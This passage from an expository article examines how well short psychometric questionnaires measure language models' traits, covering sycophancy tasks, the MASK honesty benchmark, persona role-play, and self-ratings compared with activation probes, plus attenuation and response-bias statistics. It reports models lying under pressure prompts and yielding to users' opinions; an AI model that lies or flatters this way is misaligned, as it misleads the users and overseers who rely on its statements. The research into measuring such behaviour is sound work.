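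This is the strongest evidence that a very short questionnaire can be useful for language models, but the design favours the narrow scales in several ways. Each version of the narrow questionnaire describes one of two policies, such as sticking to one's own judgement or deferring when uncertain. Each model has 54 measurements, split between the two policies, and its behaviour score is how well it follows the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model gives the first policy a 6 and follows it 90% of the time, and gives the second a 3 and follows it 40% of the time. The correlation over all 54 measurements will be close to 1 even if small differences in the ratings within each policy are unrelated to behaviour. In three of the four tasks, the results form two such clusters, so the 54 measurements amount to little more than one comparison between two policies.

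The scoring may also explain a strange negative correlation (−.59) on the social bias task, which the paper interprets as a human-like pattern in which a strong intention to be unbiased goes with more stereotyped responses. The models were about equally biased whichever policy the questionnaire described. A model with constant bias gets a low score for matching the unbiased policy and a high score for matching the intuitive one. If its questionnaire answers also favour being unbiased, the correlation is negative even though its behaviour never changed. The correlation between changes in intention and changes in the unadjusted bias score was slightly positive (.16).

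The same check supports the narrow scale for risk-taking. Models whose stated intentions differed more between the cautious and the bold policy also differed more in how they played (correlation .46). For sycophancy, the correlation was −.02.

A second problem is that the questionnaire influences the behaviour. Without a questionnaire in the conversation, models gave in to the user's opinion 55% of the time. They almost never gave in after items about independent judgement, and gave in 43% of the time after items about deferring. The BFI, which doesn't mention the task, lowered the figure to 17%. It also raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. It is therefore safer to give even a short questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation.

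When the researchers used separate conversations and combined all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive link between questionnaire answers and behaviour. The honesty result of .53 also depends on a few models, since three had correlations of .86 or more and seven had correlations of .15 or below. Assigning characters to the models made their questionnaire answers more stable across conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

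The narrow scales were also not much use for comparing models. Across the 11 models, average intention or attitude was only weakly linked to average behaviour, and only one of seven such links was statistically significant. With so few models, useful links may have gone undetected. But the correlations of .47 and .67 describe changes within a model, so they don't justify using questionnaire scores to choose a less sycophantic model.

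### When narrow items should do better

The argument for narrow items doesn't depend on this experiment. The invented trait from earlier has four facets that correlate .40 with one another. The scale of two items on the same facet correlates only .64 with the whole trait, but .87 with that facet. The table assumes a behaviour that correlates .50 with whatever drives it and is related to the other facets only through that driver. It compares the two-item scale with an imaginary inventory long enough to measure the whole trait without error.

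| What drives the behaviour | Two items on one facet | Perfect inventory of the whole trait |
|---|---|---|
| The facet that the two items measure | .43 | .37 |
| One of the other facets | .17 | .37 |
| The whole trait | .32 | .50 |

In the first row, two items predict the behaviour better than any number of items spread over the whole trait could, because the inventory includes three facets that have no influence of their own on this behaviour. In the other two rows, the inventory predicts better because the two items miss most of what influences the behaviour.

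A few narrow items are therefore a sensible choice when the researcher knows in advance which behaviour matters and can name both the behaviour and its situation in the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model will admit uncertainty about medical facts should ask about that, not about conscientiousness. The score then supports a claim about medical questions only. If the researcher relabels it "honesty" or "humility", the second and third rows apply, and the items are too few and too similar to support such a broad claim.

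Agreement also depends on how the behaviour is measured. In Hung's study, models' predictions of their own choices closely matched the choices they made, but those choices did not carry over to the points tasks. A narrow question may work because it closely resembles the test, and it can fail when the same preference is measured in another way.

The behaviour also has to be stable enough to predict. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, bias scores from sessions with and without the questionnaire in the conversation correlated .98, while sycophancy scores correlated −.02. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent (.59), but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was present. Researchers can check for this by running the behavioural task twice under different conditions before writing any items. If the two sets of results don't agree, no questionnaire,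 short or long, will predict both.

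## Can a few questions measure honesty, persona or inner state?

A dishonest respondent can say that it is honest, and the least honest respondents are the most likely to overstate their honesty. Most traits don't have this problem. Being introverted, for example, gives nobody a particular reason to claim to be talkative, so errors in self-description have little to do with the trait itself.

Suppose two models rate the statement "I never say things I believe to be false" on a seven-point scale, and an accurate answer would be 6 for model A and 3 for model B. Model A honestly answers 6. If model B overstates its honesty by two points, it answers 5, and the gap shrinks from three points to one. If it overstates by three points, the models tie, and if by four, the less honest model scores higher. Adding more items doesn't help, because model B can overstate its honesty on all of them.

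This can happen without any intent to deceive. Developers train chatbots to behave as honest assistants, and a model may learn to describe itself as honest more thoroughly than it learns to be honest. All models could then answer 7, however honest they are in practice.

Psychologists have tried to catch false self-descriptions with lie scales, whose items describe virtues that hardly anyone has. The short Eysenck questionnaire in *The Personality Trap* includes a six-item lie scale, with questions such as "Do you always practice what you preach?" A person who claims all six virtues is probably faking. The study started from 826 questionnaires completed by GPT-4o, which averaged 5.89 out of 6 on this scale. When models turned such questionnaires into descriptions of people, one description called its character "honest to a fault", treating answers that psychologists would see as a warning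 of dishonesty as a sign of honesty.

### What a scale called "honesty" might measure

Researchers use the word "honesty" for several different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the model believes matches the facts |
| Truthfulness | What the model says matches the facts |
| Honesty in the sense of not lying | What the model says matches what it believes |
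| Calibration | The model's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
| HEXACO honesty-humility | A broad human trait that combines sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty |

A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it then says "Canberra" only because a user pressed it, and still believes the answer is Sydney, its statement is true but a lie. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, but it could still knowingly put a false figure in a press release. The honesty task in *The Personality Illusion* measured calibration and consistency, so its results don't show how often the models lie.

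Honesty-humility is broader still. It has four facets: sincerity (not flattering people to get something from them), fairness (not cheating), greed avoidance (having little interest in wealth and status) and modesty (not expecting special treatment). A two-item scale has to leave out at least two of them. If the facets correlate .40 with one another, as in the invented trait used earlier, two modesty items of the same quality as before would correlate only about .35 with sincerity. Greed avoidance is an especially poor measure of honesty in chatbots. A model with no money or career can truthfully deny wanting expensive possessions, so two such items would give it a high "honesty" score whether or not it lies.

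The four facets may not even form a single trait in models. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) had GPT-4 play 310 characters and rate itself as each one on 1,710 adjectives. A factor analysis found six groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. One group was clearly about dishonesty and had an alpha of .94, but its leading adjectives had little in common with those of the human honesty-humility factor (an overlap of .08, where 1 means identical).

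The high alpha is unsurprising because the analysis had grouped adjectives whose ratings correlated. For the same reason, the negative alphas for three of the other groups are odd. Mercer and colleagues attribute them to poor groupings, but averaging the ratings of opposite adjectives without reverse-scoring half of them would also produce negative values.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

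A behavioural test avoids the circularity by observing whether the model lies. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built such a test from 1,500 examples and kept 500 of them private. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). It also has a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to say something false. In an invented version, the prompt might tell the model to write a speech for a politician who wants to claim that poverty has almost disappeared. The test then has four steps:

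1. The researcher sends the pressure prompt once and keeps the reply as the model's statement.
2. Without any pressure, the researcher asks the model three times whether the rate was above 5%. For yes-or-no propositions like this one, the researcher also asks two related questions. If the answers conflict, the test records that the model has no belief.
3. A second language model reads the replies and converts each one to "above 5%", "not above 5%" or "no clear position".
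4. A program compares the statement with the belief. If they differ, the example counts as a lie.

The honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic result matched their label in 86.4% of cases.

A high score doesn't always mean that a model told the truth, because evasive replies and examples without a consistent belief also count as "no lie". According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's online leaderboard, these make up about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. A model with unstable beliefs can therefore score better than one that knows the facts. The test also doesn't cover lies of omission.

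In early 2025, most leading models lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, the computing power used for training correlated .87 with accuracy but −.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues point out that developers often present truthfulness tests as evidence of honesty. Among these models, such a test would have favoured the larger ones for their accuracy, although they were no more honest.

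Some later models do much better. The leaderboard, which is undated, includes these scores on the 500 private examples:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 87.9 ± 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 49.5 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5 ± 1.7 |

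*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of test results published by Anthropic, reports scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two sets of scores may not come from the same examples, so small differences between them mean little.

A model's score also depends on its instructions, so it describes the model under a particular prompt. When Ren and colleagues added a system prompt telling Llama 2 to be honest, its honesty score rose by 12.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.8 points in the 13-billion-parameter version.

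### When self-report about lying works

Ren and colleagues also tested whether a model would admit to its lies. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, they asked it whether it had lied, in a follow-up that removed the pressure, for example by telling the model to step out of its role. Excluding evasive replies, GPT-4o's answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all examples. If evasions and missing beliefs made up another 25% to 35%, lies were about 60% to 70% of the remaining cases, and a model that always said "I lied" would have agreed with the labels that often. The 83.6% is clearly better than this baseline, so the circularity is not complete. But the researchers asked about one statement that the model had just made, after removing the reason to lie, and a general item such as "I am honest" has neither advantage.

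Stated preferences were also related to lying. Ren and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate how much it preferred 10 honest actions, such as returning a lost wallet, to 10 dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest actions lied less. The correlation was −.52 over all examples and stronger when the researchers left out examples on which a model had no consistent belief. This is a better result across models than most of the questionnaires discussed so far achieved, but it required 20 concrete actions rather than two or three general statements. The analysis also left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to fit a scale of preferences. Differences between developers could explain part of the link, since a company that trains its models to value honesty probably also trains them not to lie.

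### Ten scenarios also make a short scale

A behavioural test with few scenarios has the same sampling problem as a questionnaire with few questions. If a model lies in 45% of all possible scenarios, its result on ten of them has a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points. With 500 scenarios, the margin is about 4 points. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o's lying rate is 18 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If each had faced only ten randomly chosen scenarios, GPT-4o would have lied no more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27% of such tests.

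Short tests are even less useful for models that rarely lie. A model that lies in 10% of scenarios has about a 35% chance of completing ten of them without lying. A model that lies in 5% has a 60% chance, so a perfect result would hardly distinguish the two.

Published margins of error can hide this problem. The leaderboard gives Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a score of 49.5 with a margin of 0.8 points, but sampling 500 scenarios alone produces a margin of about 4.4 points for scores near 50%. The leaderboard's margin therefore probably reflects variation between repeated runs of the same scenarios, and leaves out how much the score would change with a different 500.

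The variety of questions matters as well as their number. Scale Labs divides the private examples into six types. In some, the model reports well-known facts, and in others it continues a draft that contains falsehoods, repeats an earlier false claim, invents statistics or writes disinformation. The largest type (27% of examples) gives the model private information and encourages it to tell the user something else. A test with five disinformation requests might measure how readily a model refuses harmful tasks, and five different examples could rank the same models differently.

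The prompt writers tested their prompts on seven models and looked for scenarios that made those models lie. The percentages therefore come from unusually difficult situations and don't estimate how often a model lies in everyday use.

### Playing a character and having a trait

A claim about a model's persona can be about how strongly the model expresses a character, how stable the character is, or how well the answers match an assigned profile. A single number can't describe all three. Suppose a researcher assigns three characters extraversion levels of 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. One model's characters score 1, 3 and 5, and another's score 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Both sets of scores correlate perfectly with the assigned levels, but the first model exaggerates the differences and the second barely expresses them. The average absolute error barely distinguishes the models, since it is 0.67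 points for the first and 0.60 for the second. The slope of a regression of scores on assigned levels separates them clearly, because it is 2 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

None of these figures shows whether the character is stable. To test that, the researcher has to measure the character again later in the conversation, or after the user has changed the subject or argued with it.

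*The Personality Trap* mainly examines demographic bias in the people that models invent, but it also tests how well the models' answers match an assigned personality profile. The researchers gave a model each of the 826 completed Eysenck questionnaires and asked it to describe a person who would give those answers. The model then answered the same 24 yes-or-no questions in the role of that person. The table compares GPT-4o's new answers with the original ones. Each scale has six items and is scored from 0 to 6.

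| Scale | Original mean | New mean | Original alpha | New alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.26 | 2.16 | .98 | 1.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.08 | 3.06 | .91 | .94 |
| Psychoticism | 0.85 | 0.87 | .57 | .61 |
| Lie scale | 5.89 | 5.92 | .74 | .79 |

The recovery is almost perfect, but the descriptions repeated some of the questionnaire's wording. In one description, a character "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", and one questionnaire item is about whether the respondent tends to keep in the background on social occasions. A model needs to understand the description to answer correctly, but not to have any lasting tendency of its own.

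The paper presents the high alphas as evidence that the models embody coherent personalities, since questionnaires filled in at random had alphas near zero. But the original questionnaires were already coherent. The new alphas follow the original ones closely, even for psychoticism, where both are low, so the models mostly preserved a pattern that was in the prompt.

A second questionnaire gives a slightly harder test. When the same characters answered the Big Five Inventory, their extraversion scores correlated .94 to .99 with their Eysenck extraversion scores, depending on the model, and the correlations for neuroticism were .70 to .93. So the models did more than copy answers to particular questions. But both questionnaires ask characters to describe themselves, and the description in the prompt still contained the information needed to answer both.

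The models differed more in how strongly they expressed extreme characters. When the researchers changed the original questionnaires to give every character the maximum neuroticism score of 6, GPT-4o's characters averaged 5.96 and GPT-3.5's averaged 4.05. With psychoticism at its maximum, the averages ranged from 5.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.75 for a small Llama model. These scores are useful for measuring how well a model follows an instruction, including one to play an unpleasant person, but they don't show what the model is like without the instruction.

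Very short scales look especially good in this kind of study. An alpha of .94 for six neuroticism items implies a mean correlation of .72 between items, so even two of them would have an alpha of about .84. The scale works well because the prompts create large differences between characters, and because a direct question about a trait is easy to answer when the prompt describes that trait. A researcher testing for a standing trait has to remove the profile from the prompt and look for the same tendency in the model's default behaviour. A researcher testing whether the character affects more than self-description can keep the profile but use tasks that don't mention its traits. An instruction can change a questionnaire score a great deal without detectably changing a related behaviour, as Han and colleagues found with agreeableness and sycophancy.

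### One rating for an inner state

Some researchers ask a model to rate its current state, for example how happy it is from 0 to 9. With only one item, they can't calculate alpha or use a reverse-keyed item to reveal a response bias. A behavioural test is also hard to design, because a state might change from one reply to the next without any obvious effect on behaviour. Researchers who can access a model's internal workings can compare its rating with what happens inside it.

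Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did this with eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Sixty were about everyday topics, and 40 were about topics, such as a rejected job application or a bouldering obsession, that were meant to bring out a particular state. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, with one question for each state. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so the ratings never became part of the original.

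They measured the same four states with probes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word piece. To build the happiness probe, the researchers had the model answer 20 neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. After an adjustment for numbers that vary a lot anyway, the result is a direction in the space of activations. The probe score is

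probe score = activations · direction

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A higher score means that the activations look more like those of the happy answers.

A probe could pick up something other than the intended state, so Martorell and Bianchi validated theirs in two ways that didn't involve ratings. In the first test, they steered the models, which means they added the probe's direction to a model's activations while it wrote one reply and subtracted it while it wrote another. Another language model then picked the reply that expressed more of the state, such as the happier or more focused one. It chose correctly in 63% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and state, with a median of 82%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second test, the models wrote replies under instructions such as "Please respond in the happiest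 way possible," and the researchers removed the instruction before reading the probe. The probe score was higher for replies written to express more of the state in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

The probes may still measure the mood a text expresses rather than a state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this and take no position on whether models have experiences. But a self-rating that doesn't even match the mood of the model's last reply would be a poor measure of the model's state.

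### The question changes what it measures

Over the ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose, while the corresponding probe scores fell. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. The researchers then removed the overall trend and checked whether higher ratings went with higher probe scores. When they took the probe scores before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations, and the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings in those 13. When they took the scores after the question, just before the model answered, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and the probe explained 13.6% of the variance in those 19. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% of the variance before the question and 8.4% after it.

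Random error in a single rating could make any association look weak, but it can't explain this difference, because the ratings are the same in both comparisons. The question itself moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary user message at the same point. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as much, so the change didn't come from asking about feelings. The model's ratings reflect its state while it answers a rating question, and this state has little to do with its state during the conversation.

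Even the 13.6% may be too favourable. The researchers read the second probe score from the same computation that produced the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

Steering gives better evidence that the ratings use internal information. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction throughout the conversation and the question, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change from one end of the steering range to the other was 2.1 points for happiness and about 1 point for each of the other states. Any disturbance might change a rating, so they repeated the experiment in two small Llama models with 20 random directions of the same strength. The probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones in four of eight cases, which supports the claim for some states and models but not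 for others.

In one Llama model, steering only the reply before the question barely changed the ratings, although it shifted the probe scores for that reply enormously. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. There was little sign that the model used its earlier state when answering, although in principle it could. Asking the model how it had felt during its last reply, instead of how it felt now, helped only slightly.

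### A happiness rating that isn't about happiness

A rating could depend on internal states without depending on the one it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes, read after the question. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, where 8 would be expected by chance. An analysis based on the size of the associations found that ratings were slightly more strongly associated with the matching probe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating had an association of .77 with the interest probe and only .10 with the happiness probe.

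The ratings were also not very specific to the model. A model's rating of itself was related to its rating of the user almost as strongly as to its rating of "the assistant", which is another name for the model. For focus, the link with the user was even stronger. A happiness rating may therefore partly reflect the mood of the conversation. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question about the user.

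They can also reduce the random error in a single rating without asking the question again. Martorell and Bianchi averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, instead of taking the one number the model wrote. If a model gives 5 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30%, the rating is 5.3. For happiness, this average correlated .44 with the probe after the question, compared with .31 for a single written answer. The method removes the error from random word choice, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the question or the mix-up between states.

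Larger models' ratings did not match their state before the question more closely than smaller models' ratings did. But the largest model had only 27 billion parameters, all the models ran in compressed form, and none could reason before answering. The study also used only one wording for each state. Much larger models might do better, but a researcher who wants to rely on their ratings would have to show that they do, using a measure of the state taken before the question.

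On average, the four ratings correlated .23 with one another, while the probe scores correlated −.10 before the question and .02 after it. A researcher who had only the ratings would conclude that happier models are also more interested, focused or impulsive, but the probe scores show no such general pattern.

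## How does measurement error distort a link between two traits?

Measurement error can create a correlation between unlinked traits, as may have happened with the self-ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study, or hide a real link. Random error varies from one score to the next, which pulls correlations toward zero and hides links. Errors that two scales share, such as a tendency to give high numbers, can create a correlation or reverse the sign of an existing one.

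### Random error and the attenuation formula

Suppose a researcher gives a group of models one short scale for agreeableness and another for conscientiousness. In classical test theory, the observed scores are

X′ = X + e and Y′ = Y + f

where X and Y are the true scores and e and f are random errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of the two scales, but they do increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of X′ equals that of X divided by the square root of the scale's reliability, and the same holds for Y′. The numerator therefore stays the same while the denominator grows:

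observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X′ × reliability of Y′)

Psychologists call this shrinkage "attenuation." The TIPI's alphas for these two traits were .40 and .50. If those are the reliabilities and the true correlation is .50, the expected correlation between the scores is .50 × √(.40 × .50) = .22. The shared variance falls from 25% to 5%.

The next table shows how this depends on the number of items. It assumes a true correlation of .50, two scales of equal length, and items that correlate .25 within each scale. The last column shows approximately how many respondents a study needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

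| Items per scale | Reliability | Expected correlation | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .13 | 500 |
| 2 | .40 | .20 | 194 |
| 5 | .63 | .31 | 78 |
| 12 | .80 | .40 | 47 |
| No random error | 1.00 | .50 | 29 |

To detect the expected correlation of .22, the researcher needs about 155 models instead of 29. Few studies of models in their default state test nearly that many, and even Meyer and colleagues had only 56. With 25 models, the 95% interval around an observed .22 runs from −.19 to .57, so the result is compatible with both a weak negative link and a strong positive one. Testing more models would narrow the interval, but it would still center near .22 rather than .50.

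The number of models also overstates how much information a study has. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. It also notes that its own 25 models are not independent, because they come from 17 developers and models from the same developer share training data and methods. Four versions of one company's chatbot may therefore provide little more information than one version would.

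### Why significant results overstate the link

With 25 models, a correlation must be about .40 or larger to reach conventional significance. If the expected correlation is .22, only about 19% of studies will find one that large, and they will do so because chance raised their result. Their correlations will average about .49, so a reader who sees only the significant results will think the two scores are more than twice as strongly related as they are.

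The .49 happens to be close to the true correlation of .50, as if the two distortions had cancelled out. But a researcher can't know that, and the usual correction for random error makes the estimate worse. Dividing .49 by √.20 gives about 1.1, which is impossible for a correlation. Even the smallest significant result, .40, becomes .89. The correction is meant for typical results, not ones that stand out because they are large.

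Questionnaires make this kind of selection easy because even five trait scores produce ten correlations. If all ten true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. With 25 models, any significant correlation would be at least .40 in size.

### How a shared lean creates a link

Suppose the two traits are honesty and anxiety, and that they are unrelated across models. The honesty scale has the items "I am honest" and "I tell the truth", and the anxiety scale has "I worry about things" and "I get stressed easily". All four items are forward-keyed. As in the earlier two-item example, the variances are .15 for each trait, .85 for response bias and 1 for the noise in each answer.

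As before, each score has a variance of 1.50. The same bias affects both scores, which gives them a covariance of .85. Their correlation is therefore .85/1.50 = .57, and the researcher concludes that more honest models are more anxious.

If the researcher had instead measured anxiety with "I keep my cool" and "I am relaxed", and reverse-scored the answers, the bias would have been subtracted from the anxiety score. The correlation would be −.57, and models with higher honesty scores would seem less anxious. If each scale has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item, the bias cancels out and the correlation is zero. The table also shows results for traits that really are linked.

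| True correlation | Both scales forward-keyed | One scale entirely reverse-keyed | Both scales balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| −.50 | .52 | −.62 | −.12 |
| 0 | .57 | −.57 | 0 |
| .50 | .62 | −.52 | .12 |

With forward-keyed scales, the result hardly depends on whether the traits are linked. A study of 25 models would find a significant correlation between the two unrelated traits about 85% of the time, compared with 19% for the real correlation of .50 in the previous example. Adding forward-keyed items reduces noise but not bias, so the false correlation grows, reaching .77 with ten such items per scale.

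The same scales would produce a much weaker false correlation in people, only .10 if the variances of trait and bias were swapped. A pair of short scales can therefore work well in human research and still produce a strong false link between traits of models.

Balancing only one of the two scales removes the false link, because the bias then remains in just one score. But the scores are still noisy. In the last column, a true correlation of .50 appears as .12, and a researcher would need almost 600 models to detect it reliably. More balanced items, or more runs and wordings of each item, would reduce the number of models needed.

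Social desirability can create a false link even between balanced scales, because flipping reverse-keyed answers doesn't cancel it. Suppose the traits are honesty and calmness, which both look good, and half of the .15 of variance in each score comes from a shared tendency to make a good impression. The balanced scores then have a covariance of .075 and a variance of .65, so they correlate .12. A true correlation of .50 produces the same result in the table, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

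In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) provide some evidence of a general upward shift in correlations. For each of 272 Taiwanese students, they put the student's answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and had the model answer six other questionnaires as that student. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with up to 14 billion parameters. Where two traits were uncorrelated among the students, the correlation predicted for the models was typically about .10.

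Hsu and colleagues mention acquiescence, a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, as one possible cause of the shift if reverse-keyed items didn't fully cancel it, but they didn't test this. A bias that was the same for every simulated student couldn't produce the shift, because adding the same constant to every student's score doesn't change its correlations. The bias would have to vary between students, perhaps because the models imitated the high or low numbers in each prompt.

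### Spearman's correction

If random error multiplies a correlation by a known factor, a researcher can divide by that factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X′ × reliability of Y′)

In the first example, dividing .22 by √.20 gives back the true .50. The formula is correct, but a researcher can only estimate the three numbers on its right side.

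An example in Moss (2019), *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, shows how much measurement error can lower a correlation. The scores of 488 schoolchildren on two self-concept questionnaires correlated .57, and the questionnaires had reliabilities of .56 and .55. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 1.03. A true correlation can't exceed 1, and sampling error explains this value just as well as the idea that the questionnaires measure the same thing. Moss's 95% interval for the true correlation runs from .84 to 1.

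The usual 95% confidence interval for a corrected correlation treats the reliabilities as known exactly. In Moss's simulations, with samples of 50 to 400, these intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time on average, and they did worst in samples below 200. His own method also allows for error in the reliabilities. Its intervals contained the true value 97% of the time, so they are somewhat wider than necessary.

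Correcting a correlation for measurement error makes the estimate larger but not more certain. For a correlation of .20, reliabilities of .45 and .55, and 100 respondents, the corrected value is .40. The usual interval runs from .02 to .78, and Moss's runs from −.16 to almost 1. Studies of language models often have even smaller samples. With 25 models and an observed correlation of .22, dividing the ends of the ordinary interval by √.20 gives a range from −.42 to well past 1, and this calculation assumes that the reliabilities are known.

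The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability estimate is used. Correcting an observed correlation of .22 with the TIPI's alphas gives .50, but using its test-retest correlations over six weeks (.71 and .76) gives .30. Correcting with alpha can therefore exaggerate a real link even without response bias.

### When the errors are not independent

The derivation assumed that errors were unrelated across the two scales. Response bias violates this assumption, and alpha doesn't reveal the violation. The two forward-keyed scales for honesty and anxiety each have an alpha of .67, so correcting their false correlation of .57 gives .57/.67 = .85. With ten items per scale, the observed correlation is .77, alpha is .91, and the corrected value is again .85. Both calculations recover the correlation between true scores in the technical sense, which include the bias, so the agreement between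 short and long scales doesn't confirm that the traits are linked.

Bias in only one of the two measures makes the link look weaker than it is. Suppose the researcher compares the forward-keyed honesty scale with a perfect record of how often each model lies, and the trait completely determines that record. The trait accounts for 10% of the variance in scale scores, so the correlation is √.10 = .32. Correcting for an alpha of .67 raises it only to .39, although the true correlation is 1. Correction by alpha therefore exaggerates a link when two questionnaires share a bias, but leaves the estimate far too low when a biased questionnaire is compared with behaviour.

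The alpha of −1.08 in the earlier example can't be used to correct the correlation between balanced scales. A second balanced scale for the same trait, with different items, would provide a usable estimate of reliability. The two versions would correlate .23, which is the share of trait variance in each score, and dividing the observed correlation of .12 by .23 gives the true correlation of .50.

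When two measures share a conversation, their errors can be correlated even if the keying is balanced. This may explain why the correlation of .47 for sycophancy in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* disappeared in separate conversations. Correcting that correlation for unreliability would have made it larger, although it should probably be close to zero. The paper instead attributes the disappearance to the way models produce sycophantic behaviour. It argues that a general loss of consistency between sessions would also have removed the link for honesty.

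### Correcting both measures or only one

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* corrects for error in both self-description and human ratings. This is appropriate because the paper tests whether two imperfect measures of the same models are linked.

| Scale | Reliability of human ratings | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
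| Responsiveness | .47 | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | .31 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | .62 | −.14 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .50 | .10 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .40 | .71 |

Nearly all of the correction comes from the human ratings, because the questionnaire scores were almost perfectly repeatable. For four of the scales, random error in the ratings clearly doesn't explain the near-zero correlations. The corrected correlation of .71 for verbosity is very uncertain. The interval around the observed .40 ran from −.18 to .70, and dividing its ends by √.31 gives a range from −.32 to more than 1. The reliability of .31 is itself an estimate from 25 models.

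People rated the behaviour and models answered the questionnaire, so the two sets of errors are probably independent. But the correction doesn't allow for any response bias in the verbosity and boldness scales, which kept few reverse-keyed items and which the paper advises readers to treat as forward-keyed only. The true links for these scales could therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

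Hsu and colleagues corrected only the human correlations for measurement error. To test whether models exaggerate the correlations found in people, they plotted the models' correlations against the students'. A slope above 1 means that strong correlations among the students are even stronger in the models. For the larger instruction-trained models, slopes were about 1.35 to 1.53. Random error in the students' answers could explain part of this, since it lowers the human correlations and makes the models' correlations look exaggerated by comparison.

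Correcting the students' correlations should remove that part, but the result depends heavily on which scales the analysis includes. The table shows average slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Scales in the analysis | Pairs of scales | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.79 |
| The 12 with an alpha of at least .60 | 62–66 | 0.92 |
| The 9 with an alpha of at least .70 | 36 | 0.94 |
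| The 5 with an alpha of at least .80 | 10 | 1.30 |
| The 7 questionnaires, each as one scale | 21 | 1.26 |

Models understate human correlations in the first row and exaggerate them in the last two. Hsu and colleagues prefer the last two rows and blame the low slope in the first on the BFI-10. Four of its five two-item scales had alphas between .30 and .60 among the students. These alphas probably underestimate reliability, as they did for the TIPI, so correcting with them inflates the human correlations. Correcting for just one scale with an alpha of .30 nearly doubles a correlation.

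This explains only part of the difference. Leaving out the four BFI-10 scales raises the slope from 0.79 to 0.92, and it exceeds 1 only after seven more subscales are removed, leaving ten pairs. Treating each questionnaire as one scale doesn't resolve the question either, because it combines all five BFI-10 traits into a single score. So it remains unclear whether these models exaggerate human correlations after correction.

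Hsu and colleagues always used the model's most probable answer, which removes sampling error but not the effects of wording and format. The reason for leaving the models' side uncorrected, that a model has no equivalent of the measurement error in one person's answers, is therefore too strong. In a check with one model and 50 students, changing the prompt format and how the answer was read off gave slopes between 1.33 and 1.50.

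Ignoring this error is at least cautious when testing for exaggeration, since it would make the models' correlations too low and hide some of the exaggeration. A two-sided correction would also be hard to justify here. Each prompt contained a student's actual answers, including any random error in them, so the errors in the model's scores and the student's scores aren't independent.

### Controlling for a variable measured with error

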